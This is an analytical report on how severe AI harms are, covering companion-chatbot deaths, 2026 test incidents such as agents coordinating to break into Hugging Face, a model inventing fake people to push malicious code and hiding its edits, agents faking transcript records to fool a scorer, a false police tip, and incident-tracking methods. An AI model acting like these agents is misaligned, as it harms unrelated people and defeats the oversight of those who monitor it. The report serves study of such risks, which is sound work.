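With enough users, even a rare harm is likely to happen to someone. Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users, according to a court notice from state attorneys general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If conversations pushed one user in a million into a crisis each month, that would be more than 20 people, while nearly everyone else would have good reason to think the product harmless.

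### Why the cause is harder to establish

After a database deletion, engineers can usually find the command that destroyed the data. That command was enough by itself, and without it the data would still be there. A chat transcript records exactly what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done if the chatbot had written something else or if they had never opened the app.

Distress can also drive people to chatbots, which could explain why the two occur together. The Belgian man was anxious about the climate before he started talking to Eliza. According to Garcia's complaint, a therapist who didn't know about Character.AI diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. The therapist may have missed the real cause, or there may have been several.

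A large user base makes some harm likely, but it also makes any particular harm difficult to attribute to the chatbot. At a suicide rate of ten per 100,000 people a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, about 2,000 of a chatbot's 20 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them would leave behind disturbing conversations with it. If the chatbot raised the rate by 5%, it would cause about 100 additional deaths a year, but no family could be sure that it had caused their relative's death. The chatbot might also lower the rate, but incident reports would not record the deaths it prevented. Individual cases cannot reveal these effects, but comparing users with similar people who do not use chatbots could.

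The evidence is also often private. Garcia testified that her lawyers had reviewed statements her son made in his last minutes, but that she could not see them because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

Wongbandue's case has the clearest causal chain of the three. He had no other known reason to go to New York that night, and the address came from the chatbot, so the messages very likely caused the trip. The fall was still an accident that could have happened on another hurried walk, so the chatbot contributed to his death by giving him a reason to be there. In the two suicides, the chatbots would have acted through the person's mental state over weeks or months, and the case for causation depends much more on the judgment of people who knew them.

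Incident records can lose these distinctions. The OECD runs an incident monitor whose AI-generated entries carry a notice that they do not represent its official views. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) says the death "directly resulted" from the chatbot. It also says that Eliza ran on GPT-J in one paragraph and that it was based on ChatGPT in the next. OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) calls Wongbandue's death "a direct consequence" of the system's outputs and interaction. A researcher who counted deaths from these entries would be treating a widow's firm belief and a documented train trip as equally strong evidence.

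### What follows for autonomy

These deaths show that grave harm can happen without autonomy, but autonomy may still affect severity. Comparing companion chatbots with coding agents cannot isolate its effect, because the two also differ in who uses them, for what, and in what state of mind. Millions of people, some of them children, were confiding in chatbots before agents were widely used, so a larger number of deaths linked to chatbots would not show that chatbots are more dangerous per hour of use.

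The deaths show that a chatbot that can only talk can do worse harm than a more autonomous system, so severity does not always rise with autonomy. One well-supported case is enough to show this, and Wongbandue's death is worse than anything in the six agent cases from Replit to PocketOS. His case would still be a counterexample even if both suicides would have happened without the chatbots.

Autonomy still adds a second route to harm besides persuasion. The people who arrived to collect rental cars and found no booking had not been talking to an AI system, and a chatbot that could only write replies could not have deleted their reservations. This does not establish how much harm the second route adds. Autonomy also does not remove the first route, because agents can still write misleading messages, as Replit's agent did when it falsely told the database's owner that he could not restore it.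 If Big sis Billie had also been able to buy the train ticket, the persona would have had both routes.

Harm from persuasion also shows no sign of declining as agents spread. Booth (2026) found in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of harm from the way people interact with AI, a category that includes delusions linked to chatbots, rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell. This evidence is weak because a language model sorted the reports and researchers have not fully validated that model. Growing press interest also explains part of the overall increase in incidents.

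The two routes to harm also require different safeguards. Narrower permissions would have saved PocketOS's database but would not have helped Setzer, whose chatbot could only talk. Age limits, crisis messages and a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are software address persuasion, but would not have prevented any of the deletions.

Whether chatbots or agents have done more harm so far depends on the measure. Chatbots are clearly worse by lives lost, with three deaths in these cases and none from agents. Agents are worse by the number of people affected by a single failure, since one deletion disrupted several rental businesses and their customers, while each death struck one person and a family. That could change if the count included all the users whom chatbots have left more isolated without making the news, but nobody has counted them. The financial harm is hard to rank because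 the Character.AI settlements are confidential, though the legal trouble that contributed to the company's bankruptcy may have cost more than any of the deleted databases.

The apparent trend also depends on how severity is measured. If any death ranks above any loss of property, the worst failures would be those involving chatbots, beginning in early 2023, and maximum severity would not rise when agents arrived. Severity would start near zero in 2023 and climb if the measure counted only disrupted services and destroyed data.

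## Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026 several AI developers searched their own records of what their models had done and published what they found. A company that runs a model usually holds the best record of what the model did. These investigations differ from a customer's post or a court filing because a developer can look up every command an agent ran, often with the reasoning the model wrote out beforehand, and can count the runs in which nothing went wrong. Jason Lemkin, by contrast, had only the messages of Replit's agent and whatever he could find in his database. Megan Garcia could not read some of her son's last words to Character.AI's chatbot because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

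Most of these events happened in tests or in developers' internal use, often without the safeguards that customers get, so they are only indirect evidence of how severe failures are in deployment. They still matter because some of the agents reached computers, websites and people that had nothing to do with the test.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to have no contact with the internet or the rest of the company, and left out the filters that stop its commercial models from doing this kind of work. An unreleased research model, trained for persistence and for collaboration between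 agents, did most of what followed. OpenAI sells the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a more restricted form.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of one another on a server they all used to install software. On July 8 one of them started a message board there. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave each other assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others.

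About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their task had no solution. METR's account explains more of the agents' behavior. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer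 to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting those flags, without breaking into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's report describes the known damage. The agents ran their own code on 41 server processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's live site, and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, took credentials for internal systems, and copied private data, some of which they placed in public repositories. They also changed one private code repository, but the change never reached the live product. Outside Hugging Face, they broke into a server that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used someone's account at another company for storage.

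The breach was serious for Hugging Face. The company could replace the stolen credentials, but it cannot make code private again once somebody has copied it. The listed damage does not include a destroyed database, and the breach probably mattered less to the general public than the PocketOS deletion, which left people at rental counters without a booking.

### How far to trust the logs

Full logs don't help detect misbehavior unless someone reads them. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, while following up an alert about other activity, and it concedes that earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

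Anthropic then searched its own records and reported the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The scan missed some transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

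*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, gives more detail on one of these cases. The model Claude Mythos 5 published a software package that was public for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to people with no connection to the test. In its reasoning, the model had called such a step "not okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then decided that its surroundings were fake and went ahead.

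In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, agents had faked part of the record by making it appear that they ran one command when they had run another. The fakes METR noticed were small trials, but it cannot rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. OpenAI reports that no such manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two were looking at different records. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to sort much of it.

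OpenAI also decided what the outsiders could investigate. METR's scope excluded the extent of the security compromise, so the list of damage relies on OpenAI's word and whatever Hugging Face has published. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some judgment calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. Anthropic's account also has gaps. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the company had not answered whether anyone noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23.

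### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar case in the same month. It gave agents a simulated network to break into and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. This time the internet access was deliberate. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools, and had the developers' cyber filters turned off to see the models' full ability.

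UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer for approval, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

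AISI found no harm, though it adds that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the same actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both descriptions can be correct, because nobody is known to have run the malicious code where it could do damage, but the maintainer still had to deal with a fraud, much as Scott Shambaugh had to deal with an agent's blog post.

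Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The famous deployment failures lack a comparable count of the runs that went as planned. Mythos 5's nine failures were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one agent's sustained effort.

The rate in Anthropic's first scan was very different, with IST counting six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Neither rate is Claude's overall failure rate. Anthropic selected runs in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may have had no reason to attack anything outside its test environment. In AISI's exercise, every agent had internet access and the task was hard. A faulty prompt also led some agents to believe that no permitted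 solution existed, although others misbehaved even with the information they needed. Dividing Anthropic's four incidents by all 481 million transcripts would be even less informative, because a model without internet access could not fail in this way.

### A false murder tip and a government portal

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, are milder but closer to what customers do with agents. They fall into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and ranks the cases well below its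 four cybersecurity incidents.

The best-known case took place on July 18. Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general.

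The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic told the police about the event on October 7, more than eleven weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Bing's murder accusation in 2023 was a more serious falsehood because it concerned a real person, but it stayed in the chat. The 2026 model made up a vaguer story and sent it to the police, who might have spent time on it or questioned somebody if a spam filter hadn't stopped it. The potential harm was greater in 2026, but the actual harm was still close to zero, so anyone scoring severity would have to choose which to record.

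Much less is public about an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal during a test. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, an audit of incidents by the computer scientist Mohamed Aly Bouke, records an effect outside the agent's permitted scope on June 18. OpenAI detected it on August 11, 54 days later, and disclosed it on September 24. Bouke could not determine from the published account whether the agent had any permitted way to finish its task. The case is useful mainly because it shows how long detection and disclosure can take. A government office may never notice access that causes no damage, so the developer is likely to be the only party that can report it.

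### Grading what the agents did

METR and IST have each proposed a way to rank events like these. METR grades an agent's conduct by how much supervision it would have taken to catch or stop it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, ranging from staying within the bounds of the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down.

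METR had counted 44 incidents as of June 2026. It found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and companies shared another two anonymously. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Because most of the material came from what companies chose to publish, METR cannot rule out much more severe cases.

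That count predates the Hugging Face intrusion, which would rank high for overreach because the agents knowingly went outside their task and broke through security controls. It is harder to place on the deception scale. The agents altered parts of their own transcripts, but the reasoning METR read was about fooling an automatic scorer rather than people. The Philadelphia tip would probably rank near the bottom of both scales. The agent didn't break through any security controls, and although it lied to the police, METR is concerned with agents that hide their actions from their supervisors.

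Deployed failures can also do a lot of damage while ranking low on METR's overreach scale. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database appears to have believed it was working in a staging area. If so, it did not knowingly go far beyond its task, and it would rank below a test agent that deliberately broke into a server and took nothing.

IST's scale runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. It relies on warning signs such as deception, manipulation and acquiring resources without authorization. An incident reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment into a production environment and several pieces of evidence point to the same warning sign. IST places the Hugging Face intrusion, the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July and the AISI case at Level 2 because in all of them agents acquired resources without authorization.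 The Philadelphia tip would probably rank below Level 2 by the same criteria. It reached a live website, but it was a single action in a task that involved using websites.

The three Level 2 entries had very different consequences. Hugging Face lost control of production machines and private code, while AISI found no harm in its case. IST still considers the AISI case the most concerning of the three because it combined unauthorized access with deception and the manipulation of a person. That is a reasonable view of where agents may be heading, but it means that a rise from Level 1 to Level 2 does not show whether anyone lost more than before. METR's tiers have the same limit, so neither scale can replace a measure of actual harm.

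### Whether tests say anything about products

OpenAI and AISI both stress that the test conditions differed from those of customer use. The filters were off, some tasks were impossible or seemed to be, and OpenAI allowed some agents far more computation for reasoning than its products offer. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold, the Hugging Face intrusion is weak evidence of how the average customer's agent behaves.

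A common reply to this objection is that the affected parties were real. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders in its production systems, even though those intruders were taking a test. That is a good reason to count the damage as realized harm, but it doesn't show how likely the same conduct is in a product. The incident may be better evidence of how poorly the test environment was contained than of how the agents would behave in deployment.

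*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by examining why the model attacked the open-source project. If Mythos 5 did so only because it had good reason to think everything was simulated, the behavior might disappear in ordinary work. To test this for AISI, the team rebuilt the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A mistaken belief about being in a test therefore explains only part of the conduct. These were still simulations of a hacking exercise, and they do not show how often a model would behave this way in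 ordinary work, such as fixing a website.

Anthropic's October cases arose without a hacking exercise. A summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says they occurred during work such as web search, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but it accepts that vague tasks come up every day in real use. METR also believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened during real use. So agents do work around obstacles instead of stopping, even outside special tests, but how far an agent with ordinary safeguards would go remains uncertain.

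The number of serious attempts could grow despite OpenAI's hundredfold reduction, because agents run far more often in deployment than in tests. Suppose 2% of agents in a permissive test tried to break into something. A hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000, or 200 attempts per million runs. The true figure should be far lower, since most customers never ask for anything like an impossible hacking task, but a popular product may complete a million runs very quickly.

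The test cases support a fairly narrow conclusion about severity. The agents of 2026, if they were persistent enough and had a hard task and weak containment, could do things to other people's systems that no chatbot of 2023 could have done. The worst failures in deployment could therefore be more severe than before, but the test cases don't show how severe the average failure is.

### Where the recorded incidents happened

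Bouke's audit gives the best idea of how lopsided this evidence is. He looked for incidents between January 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent had, or tried to have, an effect outside its permitted scope, and found 22 that met his criteria.

| Setting | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | 12 |
| Internal test | 6 |
| Training | 3 |
| Deployment | 1 |

In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent had an effect outside its permitted scope. The other two were experiments that confined the effect to a sandbox. An environment that should have been closed but had an open route to the outside contributed to 19 of the cases. Some agents stopped or tried to stop. Google's Gemini ended each of its three intrusions after working out that it had reached someone's real system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but a configuration error kept the command from working, and it tried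 seven more times. In that case, the test setup was more to blame than the model.

The table's sourcing rule favors incidents from tests, so the table can't establish that agents misbehave mostly there. Bouke included an incident only if there was a primary source, meaning a report from the developer or evaluator, a government body or a regulator. He used press coverage only for dates and context. Developers write such reports about their own tests, but when a customer's agent deletes something, the usual source is the customer. The only deployment entry is a production database deletion from July 2025, the month of the Replit case. The list omits the Antigravity drive and PocketOS database deletions.

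The incidents are also counted unevenly. The Hugging Face intrusion, with its 700 agents, counts as one incident, while the four that Anthropic found in its cyber tests count as four. Most of the events happened between April and July 2026, and most of the disclosures came between July and September. Part of this clustering probably reflects when developers started looking, though agents may also have become much more capable of causing trouble that spring. Anthropic published its first search nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and that search eventually led Anthropic to an incident from January that nobody had noticed. One of the 22 incidents dates from October 2025 but became public only in September 2026.

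## Incident counts and severity scores over time in public records

Developers' investigations cover a few months of 2026 and mostly concern tests. Public incident records go back much further and cover ordinary use. Both the number of recorded incidents and the number with serious harm have grown, but much of the growth comes from people using AI to deceive or abuse others, such as scammers making fake videos, rather than from AI systems misbehaving.

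### How incidents enter the records

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news coverage. Members of the public and subject experts submit reports, and editors merge the coverage of one event into a single numbered record. Booth found that the number of incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more incidents than all of 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told Booth that closer media scrutiny explains part of the increase. The database also misses incidents that journalists don't cover and stories that nobody submits.

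The AI Incident Database's editors interpret "incident" broadly. Entry 1697, for example, covers misconduct by a person rather than an AI system. A former police officer in Costa Mesa, California, reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also draws on news articles, but AI writes its entries and labels each event as an incident or a hazard. The AI can make mistakes that a human editor would probably catch. In August 2026, newspapers covered a rise in another organization's incident count, and the monitor added the story as a separate entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Adding up the monitor's entries therefore counts a statistic about incidents as another incident.

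### How the MIT tracker scores severity

Incident counts do not measure severity, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to grade the harm in every record in the AI Incident Database and classify its cause. According to MIT, the severity scale covers 13 categories of harm. Physical harm, property damage and environmental damage each get their own score, so nobody has to decide how much property damage equals one injury.

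A score of 1 means negligible harm, scores between 1 and 4 mean moderate harm, and scores of 4 and above mean severe or catastrophic harm. The model also records whether a human or an AI system caused the harm and whether the cause was intentional.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has the closest thing to a severity trend in any public record. The number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories has risen every year since 2012. From 2023 to 2024 it almost doubled, while the whole database grew by about half. If 100 incidents became 150 and the serious ones went from 10 to 20, for example, the serious share would rise from 10% to about 13%. More than half of the near-doubling therefore reflects a larger database, but the rest could be a real change in how harmful the average recorded incident was.

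This measure favors incidents that cause several kinds of harm. A scam that cost the victim money and caused lasting distress might qualify, but an incident that killed someone and scored low in every other category would not. The measure could therefore miss some of the worst failures, and it probably captures fraud and sexual abuse more readily than deleted files.

The scores are also less precise than they look. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several models matched the reviewers' later consensus at least that well, and MIT concludes that automated scoring is about as accurate as expert scoring. That seems fair, but the experts often disagreed about how much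 harm the same news reports described, so matching their accuracy is a weak standard.

Random disagreement matters less over hundreds of incidents because errors in both directions tend to cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. If a model graded deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) more harshly than people would, average severity would rise as deepfakes became more common. MIT also warns that language models can cluster their ratings in a narrow part of a scale, which could hide a real increase at the top.

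### Why a rise in misuse is not evidence about autonomy

MIT's breakdown of incidents by cause, which runs to 2025, is evidence against a growing role for autonomy. From 2021 to 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year, as did the share with an intentional cause and the share that the model attributed to humans rather than AI. The model attributed a falling share to weak capability or poor robustness, the category closest to a system simply failing. MIT now classes about half of all recorded incidents as intentional, and the most common type of system involved is a deepfake video generator.

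Over five years, malicious actors also became responsible for a much larger share of the incidents with moderate or severe harm in several categories. Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type.

In one record from 2026, scammers reportedly used a deepfake of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, to take nearly $1 million from an elderly person in Ontario. None of the seven famous failures from Bing to PocketOS has a reported financial loss of that size. But as far as anyone knows, the video generator did what the scammers asked, and people ran the scam. The severity of the harm depended on how convincing the video was and how much money the victim had, not on how autonomous the generator was.

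Average severity can rise when misuse makes up a larger share of records, even if AI systems fail just as badly as before. Suppose a database has 20 scams with an average score of 3 and 80 system failures with an average of 2 in one year. The overall average is 2.2. If the next year has 100 of each, with the same average scores, the overall average rises to 2.5. The share of system failures falls from 80% to 50%, even though their number rises from 80 to 100. For the same reason, the falling share of weak-capability failures in MIT's data does not show that such failures became rarer.

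Misuse and autonomy can overlap. Booth mentions a large cyberattack, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers used Claude Code. An agent that works for hours without supervision could plausibly make an attacker more dangerous. But an agent that follows a criminal's instructions is not misbehaving toward its user, so such attacks belong in a separate count. In many misuse cases, the records also don't identify the system, which makes its autonomy hard to judge. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

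Atherton's two roundups of new entries give some idea of the mix in 2026.

| Type of incident | Added February to April | Added May to July |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 11 | 12 |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 |
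| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| All new entries | 109 | 148 |

Entries on agents and cybersecurity fell from 11% of the total to 7%, during months when agents supposedly became a much bigger problem. The drop is weak evidence against a rise, since several prominent agent cases from late July missed the cutoff, as Atherton explains. Many of the 11 entries in the second batch concern outsiders exploiting AI. In one, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, transfer $200,000 in tokens. Others involve phishing sites and ransomware. Too few recorded cases involve an agent going wrong by itself to support a trend.

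### Misbehavior that users posted on X

A project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, addresses the question much more directly because it excludes deliberate misuse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the user or developer intended. They also included behavior that met only one part of this definition, such as an agent openly ignoring an order. One of the three researchers, Simon Mylius, also helped build the MIT tracker.

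The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehavior or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, then removed the clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 read these posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

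Incidents rose from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screen rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Credible reports of misbehavior therefore grew much faster than general complaints about AI. Over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. With controls for the volume of both kinds of posts, the trend remained statistically significant, but the estimate implied slower growth of roughly 27% a month.

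These controls account for how much people talked about AI on X, but they cannot account for how much people used agents. The software OpenClaw and several new coding models came out during the study, and if the number of agent runs also grew fivefold, the failure rate per run would not have changed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would need the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

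The scores are easy to mistake for a measure of severity.

| Score | What the scoring guide requires | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but it is partial, the behavior is minor, or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of strategic behavior in several steps, or of notable concealment | 29 |
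| 8 | The same, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behavior | 0 |

Each score combines the strength of the evidence with the seriousness of the conduct, so a blurry screenshot of alarming conduct and a perfect transcript of trivial conduct can both score 5. Damage has little effect on the score. The only incident to score 8 was the matplotlib blog post, which destroyed no data. An agent that wiped a company's servers through an obvious misunderstanding could score 1, because mundane errors count as noise under the scoring guide. With a few exceptions, a post without a transcript was supposed to score 0, however large the loss.

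This mixture also makes the 4.9-fold increase harder to interpret. If users started attaching full screenshots more often, more posts would reach a score of 5 even if agents behaved as before. The researchers mention better evidence as a possible explanation. The scoring seems reasonably reliable, at least on a small sample. Agreement between two human reviewers was 0.70 on 52 posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against their consensus.

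### What the study found about harm

The model also had to grade harm on a separate scale from 0 (none) to 6 (catastrophic). Low harm needs only routine correction, medium harm needs unusual effort or expertise, and high harm is severe, disruptive or requires outside help. This scale is much more useful for studying severity, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues did not publish the distribution of scores, either overall or by month. The form that the model had to fill in also left out two of the seven levels, "very low" and "catastrophic".

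The researchers describe most of the harm as limited, minor or easy to repair, since agents mainly worked with code and data that had backups. In one exception, a coding agent deleted the systems that held 2.5 years of student work. In another, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency project's funds sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60%. The researchers describe the Antigravity deletion as potentially irrecoverable, although the user had copies of most of the files on another drive.

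The most severe case in the collection is an alleged murder-suicide. According to a lawsuit, a user's conversations with ChatGPT reinforced paranoid beliefs. The case involved persuasion and no AI agent, as did the deaths linked to companion chatbots.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found that the more harmful cases were the hardest to attribute to scheming. A misunderstood instruction could explain the deleted databases and the token transfer just as well. Scheming and damage could therefore increase independently of each other.

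### Later figures from the same project

The project continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 since the start of the year. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent removed an Australian gym member from the waiting list for a morning class so that its own user could have the place. The agent later apologized but could not restore the other person's position.

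The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) calls this a record pace, but July's count was about the same as in the last month of the original study, which ended on March 12 and had 319 incidents. June had only around half as many. At 47% growth a month, July would have had well over 1,500. Unless the observatory changed its methods in between, the steep winter rise did not continue, and July's near-doubling was largely a recovery from a quiet month.

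OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face in July, and heavy coverage of that attack may have made users more likely to notice and post about misbehavior by their own agents. The count could have risen for that reason even if agents' behavior had not changed.

The observatory found that a growing share of incidents were of higher severity. It defines severity as the degree of deception or misalignment, so this finding does not directly show that failures are causing more harm. Most incidents still caused no significant harm. As with METR's grades, an agent that lies to its user about a finished test may rank above one that honestly reports having deleted the wrong folder, even though the second user lost more.

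### Which biases affect counts and which affect average severity

Growth in use most directly inflates incident counts. It raises average severity only if people also give agents more important work, and that would be a real increase in severity.

News selection lowers incident counts, because it leaves most incidents out. It can also create a trend in average severity, but only because reporters' preference for dramatic stories changes over time. When reporters first take an interest in AI, they cover small failures too, which raises the count and lowers the average severity. Once a type of failure becomes familiar, as rude chatbots did after Bing, they report only the serious cases, and the average rises.

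New sources increase incident counts and can raise or lower average severity. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries added between May and July came from Kosovo. Most involve fake political videos and images, which probably have low severity scores and lower the average.

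Developers' disclosures are another new source. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) covers a reporting system that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, when it also disclosed six more incidents. A rise in recorded incidents that autumn could therefore reflect OpenAI's decision to publish. Laws in the European Union and California also require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. If those reports became public, they would add few incidents but raise the average severity.

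Reporting delays make recent counts too low. Summer Yue lost her emails in February 2026, but the AI Incident Database did not add the case until at least May. A chart of incidents by date of event will therefore tend to dip at the end until later reports fill it in. The effect on average severity is hard to predict. A destroyed database may make news within hours while a minor fault may surface months later, which would make recent incidents look too severe at first. Late reports of severe cases would have the opposite effect. Deaths linked to chatbots often become public through lawsuits, and the AI Incident Database added one suicide from July 2025 about a year after it happened.

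Duplicates inflate counts and give famous cases too much weight. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed many of them, reducing 112 posts about Yue's inbox to a single incident. But they entered the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's company database twice, once from a post in October 2025 and once from a post in December. The deletion happened in July, before their study period began. They also counted a later Replit failure twice and treated a roundup post about several agents as an incident. A few such errors cannot explain a fivefold rise, but they show that the date of a post is a poor substitute for the date of a failure, and nearly every one of the 698 incidents rests on a single post.

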